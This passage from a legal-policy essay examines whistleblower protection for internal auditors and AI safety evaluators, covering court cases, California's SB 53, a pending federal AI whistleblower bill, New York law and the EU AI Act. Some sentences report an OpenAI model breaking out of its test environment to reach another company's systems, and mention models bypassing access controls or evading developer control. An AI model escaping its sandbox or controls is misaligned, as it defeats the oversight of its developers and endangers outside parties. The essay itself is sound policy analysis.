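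The outcomes of the claims would matter as much as the number of claims. If judges threw out most of the additional claims early, that would support the *Huffman* court's fear. A rise in claims that employees won would mean that the old rule had been blocking good cases. The number of claims could also fall if employers who faced liability stopped punishing auditors for their findings.

None of this would show whether employers had become afraid to dismiss poor auditors, because a dismissal that never happens produces no claim to count. The researcher would need personnel records to find that out. She could check whether employers kept more of the auditors whose work had failed an independent quality review than they did before the reform.

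## Does protection cover the investigation or only the report?

Most whistleblower statutes protect people who pass on information, but few cover how they obtained it. An auditor can therefore make a protected report and still face dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution for opening a file, running a test or keeping a copy. Oversight staff run this risk more often than employees who come across wrongdoing by accident.

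A few laws do protect some investigative work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee of a listed company who assists an investigation of suspected fraud, including one run by her supervisor or by a colleague with authority to investigate misconduct. The False Claims Act's original retaliation clause covered investigating for a lawsuit as well as bringing one. But both clauses protect only lawful acts, so neither entitles an employee to break the law to get information.

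### The teacher who broke into a school network

Michael Evans taught information technology at Bolton School in England. The school's new computer system had a supposedly secure network for teaching staff, and Evans set out to show that pupils could get into it. He told his head of department what he intended to do and told the headmaster afterwards, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Unfair dismissal and protected disclosure*. He used a pupil's computer to disable some of the network's service accounts (Barnett, 2006, *When is disclosure not disclosure*). The school gave him a formal warning, and he resigned after losing an internal appeal.

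Evans claimed that the school had punished him for disclosing a breach of its legal duty to keep personal data secure. *Bolton School v Evans*, the short Court of Appeal ruling that gave him permission to appeal, describes the two earlier decisions. The Employment Tribunal found for him, but held him one quarter to blame because he had not involved his line manager enough and had brought in a third party to decrypt passwords. The Employment Appeal Tribunal agreed that he had made a protected disclosure, but held that the first tribunal was wrong to treat the break-in as part of it. As XpertHR's *Case notes* summarises the decision, misconduct does not become a disclosure just because the employee meant it to show that his concerns were reasonable.

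Lord Justice Sedley, who gave permission to appeal, doubted whether this was right. He pointed out that an employer who dismisses a whistleblower nearly always believes it is doing so for misconduct. If that belief is enough, the statute may protect very few people.

The full appeal in *Bolton School v Evans* failed in November 2006. In this final ruling, the judges gave the word "disclosure" its ordinary meaning. Parliament had set out in detail which disclosures qualify for protection, and the judges saw no reason to think it had also intended a special meaning for the word. Evans made a disclosure when he told the headmaster about the weakness, but he had disabled the accounts before that. The judges also accepted that the school had given him the warning for his "irresponsible conduct" and not for telling it that the system was insecure.

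There is good reason to treat the investigation separately from the report. If a break-in became lawful whenever it exposed a real weakness, employees could ignore security rules and hope to find something that justified doing so. Evans also needed only a reasonable belief, not proof, so he could have reported his suspicion and asked someone to test it.

That answer is less satisfactory for people who test systems for a living. A suspicion that someone could trick an AI model into giving dangerous instructions carries little weight until a tester has done it. For these staff, the employer's authorisation is important. Evans had some kind of permission, since Sedley described him as having tested the system "albeit with permission", but the Employment Appeal Tribunal still saw the disruption as unauthorised. A security tester with a written assignment to break into the network would have been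 in a much stronger position, because the school could not easily have called the same act indiscipline.

### Richard Boyle and the preparation of a disclosure

In Australia, the same separation led to a criminal prosecution. Richard Boyle collected debts for the Australian Taxation Office. In 2017 he complained internally about its excessive use of notices that let it take money directly from taxpayers' bank accounts, and in 2018 he took his allegations to the broadcaster ABC. The allegations led to reforms at the tax office, according to InDaily Queensland's *Calls for reforms after ATO whistleblower’s years-long ordeal* (2025). Prosecutors nevertheless laid 66 charges against him.

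Boyle relied on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, the whistleblower law for Australian federal officials. A judge rejected this defence in 2023, and Boyle's appeal failed the following year. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *No Criminal Conviction for ATO Whistleblower Richard Boyle* reports that the appeal judgment treated going to the press as protected, but not the steps he took to build his case.

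In May 2025 Boyle pleaded guilty to four charges in a deal under which prosecutors dropped the other 62 (InDaily, *Tears as ATO whistleblower walks free*, 2025). Karmactive's *Boyle Whistleblower Case* lists the four charges as disclosing protected information, making a record of protected information, recording a private conversation with a listening device, and recording another person's tax file number. Patrick (2025) says in *One Last Swipe* that Boyle committed the offences while preparing his disclosure, and that the tax office asked the court to record a conviction. On 28 August 2025 the judge declined to do so and imposed a 12-month good-behaviour bond of A$500. She found that he had "genuinely believed at the time" that his actions were justified (University of Technology Sydney, 2025).

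The lenient sentence did not change the rule, so an official who makes a protected disclosure can still commit a crime by collecting the evidence for it. Without that evidence, a journalist or regulator has little reason to believe the official. The tax office also had a serious concern, because it holds financial records on millions of people, and excusing any copying done to prepare a disclosure would let its staff build private collections of those records. But that danger more easily justifies limiting protection for preparatory acts than refusing it altogether.

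Reform has been slow. After Boyle lost his appeal, the Human Rights Law Centre called on the government, in *Whistleblower Richard Boyle’s appeal rejected*, to keep its promise of comprehensive changes to the law. UTS described a proposal, current in September 2025, for a whistleblower ombudsman who would oversee the Act, investigate and help to resolve disputes. An ombudsman might have helped Boyle before he went to the press, but the office alone would not protect the preparation of a disclosure.

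### An auditor who took the bank's files

Charles Matthew Erhart was a professional auditor, so his case is closer to that of oversight staff. He joined BofI Federal Bank in San Diego in September 2013. According to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023), the jury heard that someone asked him to remove a negative finding from an audit report because it might come out in a class action. The jury also heard that he received a less favourable evaluation after he put concerns in writing, and that a senior vice president said within earshot of him that if he kept turning over rocks, he would find a snake and get bitten.

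On 5 March 2015, Erhart's supervisor, Jonathan Ball, walked out during an inspection by the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Erhart called in sick the next morning and contacted the OCC. The bank opened the locked cabinets at his workstation and found a memorandum about suspected wrongdoing by its chief executive, Greg Garrabrants. It then tried to dismiss Erhart for missing one morning, although its policy was to dismiss people after three days of unexplained absence. Erhart asked for medical leave before the bank could deliver the dismissal letter, and in June it dismissed him for not coming back.

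Erhart had taken about 500 pages of paper documents and a USB drive of audits that Ball had left with another auditor, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2023). Security measures on Erhart's work laptop stopped him from downloading files for the OCC, so he sent them through his personal email account. Some concerned Garrabrants's own taxes and bank accounts. Erhart also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers, for safekeeping, and opened some files on his girlfriend's computer.

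He sued the bank in October 2015. *The New York Times* reported the suit the next day, and the share price of the bank's parent company fell 30 per cent. The bank countersued within days. Its claims included breach of his confidentiality agreement, conversion (wrongly taking someone else's property), disloyalty and computer crime.

In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), the bank asked the Southern District of California to rule before trial that whistleblower law gave Erhart no defence. The court mostly refused. The judge accepted that the bank had strong reasons for secrecy, since the files included its strategic plan and customers' private information, but she weighed those reasons against the public interest in whistleblowing separately for each thing Erhart had done.

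| What Erhart did, or allegedly did | The judge's ruling before trial |
|---|---|
| Gave information to the OCC and the SEC | The bank could not enforce the agreement against this |
| Copied and removed files | Protected if reasonably necessary to support his allegations; a question for the jury |
| Sent files to his mother and used his girlfriend's computer | Protected if he was saving relevant evidence from a danger he reasonably feared; a question for the jury |
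| Gave confidential information to the press | Not protected, but the bank had not shown that he did it |
| Described confidential matters in his lawsuit | Protected if reasonably necessary to pursue his claim; a question of fact |

The "reasonably necessary" test came from the Ninth Circuit's 2011 decision in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics*. Cafasso had copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's data, or tens of thousands of pages, after looking only at the file names. The court said that no exception for whistleblowers could cover copying like this, and that an employee seeking one would have to justify what she took. Erhart said he had chosen each document because it related to a particular allegation, and had properly opened them all in his audit work.

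Erhart's case went to trial in 2022. The jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining counterclaims and awarded him $1 million for retaliation. It added $500,000 because Garrabrants had told investors and analysts that Erhart was incompetent. On appeal, the bank argued that it would have dismissed anyone who failed to return from leave. The Ninth Circuit's *Charles Matthew Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025) upheld the verdict, noting that the bank had offered no evidence of dismissing anyone else for that reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025, according to Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025).

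This result gives auditors only limited reassurance. The jury did not explain its verdict, so it is unclear whether jurors thought the copying was justified or rejected the counterclaims for some other reason. The bank's appeal concerned his claims, so the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the copying.

Garrabrants also sued Erhart personally in California state court, over the documents about his own finances. In 2021 a jury found that Erhart was whistleblowing in good faith and awarded Garrabrants only $1,502, but the trial judge then ordered Erhart to pay $1,314,260 in legal fees and about $66,000 in costs. In December 2023 the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment because of errors in the jury instructions. One instruction defined theft without requiring intent to steal.

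Erhart's job helped him in that appeal. The judges thought a jury could find that he had acted in good faith, partly because Ball had asked him to look into the transactions and because auditors could open only the records they needed for their current audits. Although an assignment to investigate counts against an auditor under the job-duties exclusion when she reports what she found, it helps her when the dispute is about how she obtained her evidence. This explains why Garrabrants told the federal jury that Erhart had "deviated from his audit scope".

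### How courts weigh the taking of documents

American courts disagree about how much copying of company documents to allow. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia enforced a confidentiality agreement against an employee who said he was a whistleblower. It refused to let disgruntled staff take large quantities of documents because some might prove useful. In *Deltek* (2016), an appeals court sided with a woman who had forwarded company documents to a home email account she shared with her husband. She had chosen only relevant documents and had reason to fear that colleagues would shred them.

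New Jersey's highest court set out a fuller test in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, believed her company had promoted a man over her because of her sex. She copied more than 1,800 pages of company documents and gave them to her lawyers. After she sued, she received the man's performance appraisal in the ordinary course of her work and copied that too. The company dismissed her after her lawyer used the appraisal while questioning a witness.

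The court told judges to consider how the employee got the document and whom she showed it to. Her conduct is easier to justify if she received the document in her work and gave it only to her lawyer than if she took it from a colleague's drawer or passed it round the office. Judges should also consider whether the document contains trade secrets, legal advice or private information about other people, and whether she broke a clear company policy that the employer enforces consistently. They should then weigh the document's relevance against the disruption to the business, and ask why she copied it instead of describing it to her lawyer, who could have demanded it in the lawsuit. Finally, they should consider the purpose of the discrimination law.

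The court restored the jury's verdict in Quinlan's favour. The trial judge had told the jurors that the company could dismiss her for taking the appraisal but not for her lawyer's use of it. That is a fine distinction, and an employee deciding whether to copy a file cannot know how a judge will later balance seven considerations. The test may protect her job, but it does not guarantee that she will escape prosecution. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the same court allowed the prosecution of a school-board clerk who had taken documents to use in her own employment case.

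### What European and American statutes excuse

Under Article 21(3) of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, a person who reports a breach incurs no liability for acquiring or accessing the information, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence", in which case national criminal law governs her liability. The Directive's preamble gives physical trespass and hacking as examples of such offences. It also says that the immunity should cover someone who copies documents she may lawfully read, or removes them from the premises, even if her contract forbids it.

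The Directive is more generous than *Quinlan*, because a breach of contract does not remove its protection. An auditor who copies an audit file for the regulator would probably qualify if her report meets the Directive's other conditions. Someone in Evans's position could have difficulty, since breaking into a network may well be a crime in itself. The word "self-standing" is meant to limit the exception for crimes, but it leaves much to national law. If a country makes it a crime to copy any confidential business record, an employer could argue that the exception applies to almost everyone who takes a file.

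The American trade-secret immunity, which Congress enacted in 2016 as section 1833(b) of title 18, covers disclosing information but not obtaining it. An employee does not break federal or state trade-secret law by disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The section expressly does not excuse acts that other laws forbid, such as unlawfully accessing material.

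Section 1833(b) would have helped Erhart with trade secrets in the files he gave the OCC, but not with the email to his mother or with Garrabrants's claim for invasion of privacy. It also does not clearly cover an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law.

### Witnesses and the people who question them

An internal inquiry also depends on people who answer questions, and the Supreme Court protected them under Title VII in *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville* (2009). Vicky Crawford worked for Nashville's local government, which was investigating rumours that a senior official harassed women. When a human-resources officer asked her whether she had seen inappropriate behaviour, she described what the official had done to her. The employer took no action against him but dismissed Crawford and two other women who had accused him, citing embezzlement in Crawford's case.

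The lower courts ruled against Crawford because she had only answered questions and had not started the complaint. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. It held that a person can oppose discrimination by describing it when asked, and that it would make no sense to protect an employee who volunteers an accusation but not one who says the same words when questioned. Without that protection, witnesses who had seen what happened to Crawford would have had good reason to say nothing.

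This reasoning does not easily extend to the officer who asked the question, because she only collected the accusation that Crawford made. Two justices who agreed with the result wanted to limit the ruling to active and purposive opposition, which would exclude neutral note-taking. If the investigator then presses her employer to act, she has a good claim in courts that follow *DeMasters*, but she may lose, as Brush did, in courts that still apply the manager rule.

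Sarbanes-Oxley suits investigators better because its wording makes assisting an investigation a protected act in itself. A company could object that the person running an inquiry is not assisting it, but that reading would be strained when she is gathering evidence for the audit committee that will decide how to respond.

### What an AI evaluator could safely do

A law that protects an evaluator's reports does not automatically protect everything she does to produce them.

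Running the 10 tasks in her assigned biological-risk test is the part of her work that carries the least legal risk for her. The company could make little use of *Bolton School*, because it cannot plausibly call an assigned test misconduct. She might still need role protection if the company dismissed her before she reported anything.

Testing beyond her assignment is much riskier. If she scores the model on an extra set of tasks, using access she already has, that is probably not protected in itself. But it is a mild offence, and the company would struggle to show that it dismissed her for this if other testers do the same without being punished. BofI lost its appeal on a similar point. If she borrows a colleague's password to reach a version of the model that her team may not open, she is in Evans's position or worse, and may have committed a crime.

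The company has good reasons to enforce such limits. A test for dangerous abilities can produce dangerous instructions, and a model with access to other computers can do damage if nobody has isolated it properly. Supervisors may have approved the original test because they had planned for those risks, but they could not have planned for a test they knew nothing about. If she thinks the assigned test is too narrow, her safest course is to ask in writing for a wider one. If the company refuses, she can report the refusal as evidence, although it might not show that anyone has broken the law.

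Keeping transcripts, the written records of the model's answers, raises the same problem as Erhart's files. She can safely leave them where the company stores its test results and note the date, model version and file names. Copying them to a personal account would probably breach her contract. American courts might still excuse the copying if she took only the transcripts that supported her concern and had good reason to fear that someone would delete them. She would find it very hard to justify taking home a transcript that explains how to make a pathogen, because it could endanger people outside the dispute. A court is unlikely to excuse her for taking the model's weights, the files that would let others run it, when a list of scores would support the same allegation.

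Where she sends the results matters as much as what she keeps. Her letter to the Attorney General is much safer than a message to a journalist. If she reasonably suspects a breach of the law, the trade-secret immunity should cover any secrets in a confidential letter, and a judge would probably refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against it. She can also consult a lawyer in confidence. Sending files to a relative for safekeeping is a bad idea, even though Erhart's jury rejected the bank's claims. She would have to defend that choice separately, and the relative could end up in court too. BofI also sued Erhart's mother and former girlfriend.

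Her letter can leave out the transcripts and state the score, the framework's limit and the company's plan to release the model anyway. The Attorney General's office can then ask the company for the records, but this works only if they still exist when it asks. If a developer kept test logs that no manager could alter or delete, its evaluators would have less reason to make private copies, so the developer would have a much stronger objection to them.

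## Which laws protect safety evaluators employed by AI developers

Willis, the soil inspector, lost his case partly because finding problems was his job. By contrast, California's SB 53 protects some warnings at AI developers only when they come from people whose job is to deal with the risk. An evaluator who tells her manager that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon may have a claim, while a salesman who gives the same warning may not.

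Few other laws directly address safety evaluators employed by AI developers. A bill on AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since May 2025 but has not passed, so evaluators in the United States depend mainly on the law of the state where they work. New York and the European Union protect evaluators through whistleblower laws that apply to every industry.

### California's two tiers

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees of any company who report that a developer has broken the law, even when making such reports is part of their job. SB 53 gave employees more violations to report by turning several voluntary safety practices into legal duties. According to LawAI, employees can now report, for example, that their company has made a materially false statement about its safety framework, has not followed the framework, or has failed to report a critical safety incident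 to the state within 15 days.

A dangerous model may not break any of these rules, so the California Legislature added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code to protect reports of danger even when nobody has violated anything. The section protects only "covered employees", who must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" and work for a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

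| | Report of a violation | Report of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Any employee | A covered employee |
| What she must have reasonable cause to believe | The employer has broken the law | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Who can receive it | A public agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
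| Main provision | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |

Covered employees can also use section 1107.1 to report breaches of SB 53 itself, so for those reports they have both sections.

LawAI sees some merit in limiting danger reports to covered employees, because the people responsible for these risks are usually best placed to judge them. But other employees may notice a danger first. Section 1107.1 does not protect a data engineer who reports that a model has been bypassing its access controls unless her job includes managing that kind of risk. If it doesn't, she would have to find a legal violation to report or persuade a covered colleague to make the report.

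### Who is a covered employee?

LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide how far the definition extends. A narrow reading might include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks, while a broad one could include anyone who works on information security. Every security engineer is in some sense responsible for preventing unauthorised access to a model's weights, which counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property.

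An evaluator who tests whether models will help with biological weapons should qualify on either reading, because her tests assess a catastrophic risk, and harm from such a risk is a critical safety incident. Evaluators who test for other failures have a weaker claim to protection. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives children harmful advice, or whether a model rejects loan applicants because of their race, may not be assessing the risk of any critical safety incident.

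The definition also depends on the employee's responsibilities, which her employer controls. If a company moves an evaluator to a product team and she then reports a danger she found before the move, the company could argue that she was no longer a covered employee when she reported it. A court might well reject this argument, since it would let a company remove the protection by reassigning anyone who seemed likely to report a danger. But the definition does not mention former responsibilities, so she would be safer reporting before the move.

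SB 53 does not protect every safety warning a covered employee might make. For example, a security engineer may be a covered employee because a theft of model weights could cause $10 million in losses. But if she warns that such a theft is likely, section 1107.1 protects the warning only if the danger also results from a catastrophic risk or the company has breached SB 53. LawAI similarly criticizes the Act for requiring companies to report critical safety incidents without protecting employees who warn that one may happen.

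Coverage also depends on the employer, because section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers. Section 1102.5 still protects an evaluator at a developer of smaller models. In January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, based on what companies had disclosed about their training runs. The number has probably grown since.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

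A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
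- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI calls the threshold unprecedented and says the wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough. It also criticises the single-incident rule, because a model could contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places without any one incident reaching the threshold. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out does not count either, however large.

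The threshold is mainly about the size of the harm rather than its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 5,000 people could qualify, if a court considers that chance material, while a near-certainty of killing 40 people and injuring nobody else could not, although the expected number of deaths is similar (50 and 40). Evaluators rarely know either the size or the probability of the harm. A test can show that a model completes certain laboratory-planning tasks, but the number of people who might die as a result depends on who uses the model and what else they need. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but she still has to connect a test score to a disaster large enough to meet the threshold.

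Biological tests raise a further problem because the definition excludes information that people could obtain in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If an evaluator reports that the model explained how to grow a dangerous virus, the company can reply that the same information is in textbooks. Her report is much stronger if she has compared the model with people who had only a search engine. For example, if the model passes 7 of 10 tasks and the people pass 2, she has evidence that the model adds something, but if the people pass 6, she may have little danger to report.

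The thresholds also exclude some serious warnings about cybersecurity. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear what protection an employee would have had for warning a government body about this risk beforehand. An unsupervised cyberattack is a kind of event that section 1107.1 covers, but a break-in at one company is unlikely to injure 50 people or cost $1 billion. The employee would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to something much worse.

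### Reports in the line of duty under section 1107.1

The older section 1102.5 expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's job duties. Section 1107.1 follows much of its wording but does not mention job duties, so a developer could try to argue that section 1107.1 does not protect those disclosures.

The argument that SB 53 excludes warnings made as part of an employee's job is weak. The law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for dealing with risk, so most of her warnings about risk will be part of her job. Excluding those warnings would protect an evaluator only when she strayed outside the work that made her a covered employee. The legislature is unlikely to have chosen safety staff for special protection and then excluded nearly everything they report. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes.

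Any remaining doubt mainly affects reports of danger. An evaluator who reports a violation can rely on section 1102.5, which SB 53 leaves intact, but no express wording covers her if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

### Recipients, the internal channel and remedies

Section 1107.1 protects an evaluator who reports a danger only if the report goes to a recipient the section lists. The Office of Emergency Services is not on that list, although it receives incident reports from developers and must let the public report incidents too. An evaluator who believes that a model is dangerous but breaks no law would therefore be safer reporting to the Attorney General, who is on the list. Inside the company, the report must go to someone with authority over the evaluator or to a covered employee who investigates such reports. A company lawyer or human-resources investigator may be neither,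 even if handling complaints is part of the job.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it need not share a report with anyone accused in it. A junior evaluator's concerns can therefore reach the board without her writing to it directly, though this may take up to three months.

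LawAI points out that an employee can use the anonymous process if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause for that belief. An evaluator who reports an honest but poorly supported worry has therefore used the process properly, but section 1107.1 may not help her if managers work out who she is and dismiss her.

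Anonymity is also less useful to an evaluator than to most employees. If only three people have access to a test and one of them reports its result, her managers have few people to suspect. She might do better to sign the report, because if she is dismissed after reporting anonymously, she will have to prove that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected the report was hers.

The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the civil penalty is small. LawAI notes that SB 53 kept California's existing maximum of $10,000 per violation, while a large developer that breaches the Act's transparency rules faces up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of that revenue.

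The employee's right to ask for an injunction probably matters more than damages. A court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the developer violated the section, and it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking. The order stays in force during an appeal. An injunction would not stop a release, but an evaluator who got her job back within weeks might still be able to test the model. Damages won three years later would come too late to influence the release she objected to.

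Section 1107.1 also does not require anyone to act on a warning. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. He can pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. From January 2027, his office must publish anonymised information each year about the reports it has reviewed, which should give the first official evidence of whether evaluators use the law.

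### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans.

The bill is largely a response to events at OpenAI. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. According to LawAI, they complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection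 Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports that Grassley's office also obtained a letter from whistleblowers to the head of the SEC about OpenAI's allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements.

The bill would protect an employee who reports one of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
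- a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

Under the bill, an evaluator could report to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. The danger she reports would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. The bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the statute for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe under that wording. The bill also covers contractors. Successful claimants would get their jobs back, with double back pay and compensation, and no employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

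### How a court might treat the bill's silence on job duties

S. 1792 does not mention job duties and, unlike SB 53, has no definition that singles out safety staff. A court would have to decide whether an employee's duties affect protection, as courts have done with the older statutes.

Evaluators would have the better argument if a developer claimed that the bill doesn't cover reports they make as part of their job. The bill protects people for "providing information", which is close to the wording of Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Labor Department's review board held in *Robinson* that Sarbanes-Oxley protects an auditor's reports even if making them is her job. Complaints under the bill would also go first to the Labor Department, which would probably apply the same reasoning.

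But an employee can take her claim to federal court if the Department has not decided it within 180 days, and a judge could follow *Riddle*, in which the bank investigator lost. The employer would point out that the bill lacks the job-duties wording of the 2020 money-laundering law. It could also cite *Reed*, a False Claims Act case in which the Tenth Circuit required compliance staff to go beyond their assigned duties to be protected. S. 1792 forbids retaliation "because of" a protected act, so a court might similarly ask whether a routine test report gave the employer notice that the evaluator was accusing it of anything. Congress could resolve most of this dispute by adding the money-laundering law's job-duties wording to the bill before passing it.

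The bill's definition of a danger report creates a more serious problem for evaluators. A danger counts as an "AI violation" only if the employer has also failed to respond to it appropriately. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a critique from two groups that want the bill passed, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend deleting this condition. They argue that it makes the employee prove both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, and that employers could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. They expect courts to take years to decide what counts as an appropriate response.

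The condition particularly disadvantages an evaluator because she is often the first to find the danger. When she files her report, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so she has no failure to disclose. A colleague who later complains that managers ignored her report has a much better claim. The effect is similar to that of the job-duties exclusion, although the bill's drafters may not have intended it. An evaluator could reduce the risk by following up in writing if the company does not act, but her employer might dismiss her before then.

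Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. A researcher who reports a breach of California's framework rules would get no federal protection unless she could also show a failure to respond to a danger. They propose that the bill also cover violations of state AI laws.

Another of their proposals would have courts presume retaliation, subject to rebuttal, whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would help evaluators a great deal, but it would revive an old objection, which worried the judges in *Huffman*. If an evaluator's weekly reports are protected, the presumption would apply to any discipline she ever received. It would be easier to defend if each new report restarted the 90 days only when it raised a danger or violation she had not reported before.

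An evaluator may have only 90 days to file a retaliation complaint under the bill. She must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and the bill sends such complaints through the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that sets this deadline. Gitau and colleagues list the bill's long time limit among its strengths, describing it as six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the key facts, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten years. But that limit applies to lawsuits. A court might decide that Congress wanted the longer period to apply throughout, but filing within 90 days avoids the risk that it won't.

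### Congress in December 2026

The bill S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block.

In June he and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the bill at the start of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on chip exports. If the whistleblower provisions do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them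 in the next one, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a separate House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a ban on retaliation against employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law. The remedies are similar to those in S. 1792, but the summary does not mention dangers that break no law.

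For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development, but not general laws. This could leave Californian evaluators with less protection. Section 1102.5 applies to every employer, so it should survive. Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, so a court might well find that the federal law overrides it. An evaluator would then lose her protection for reporting dangers, though she would still be protected when reporting violations.

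The draft was later split into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of these had reached the House floor by 17 September. The frontier-safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, announced on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists nine sections, none of them about whistleblowers.

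The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets. A ban on retaliation does not fit easily into any of these areas, so section 1107.1 is more likely to survive this bill than it was to survive the earlier draft. The company's duty under California law to follow its own framework probably would not survive, but the bill contains a federal version of that duty, and section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico has reported that Trahan is reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws.

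### New York and the European Union

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, gives evaluators much of the protection that S. 1792 would provide. Since January 2022 it has protected an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's activity, policy or practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The protection applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", so an evaluator in New York can report a legal but dangerous activity as part of her job. She does not need to show that 50 people might be hurt, and LawAI says the law covers significant harm to even one person.

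An evaluator can report to a supervisor or a public body, object to the activity, or refuse to take part in it. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, except in situations such as an imminent and serious danger. She will usually have done this already in her test report. The section protects her less on causation, because it lacks California's contributing-factor test and gives employers a defence if they acted for other reasons.

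New York also has a frontier-safety law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Breaches of the Act will be violations of law, so section 740 should protect employees who report them. The Act changes less for whistleblowers than SB 53 did in California, because New York already protected reports of danger.

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. The Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an evaluator who finds that her employer has skipped this work can report it as a breach.

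The Directive protects information about breaches, including potential breaches that are very likely to occur, and it counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach. It does not cover danger as such. Once the employee shows that she reported a breach and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had good reasons for what it did. She can also report to the authorities without reporting internally first. Her main difficulty, which auditors share, is that a routine report to her manager may not count as a report through the official channel.

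### Contracts and company promises

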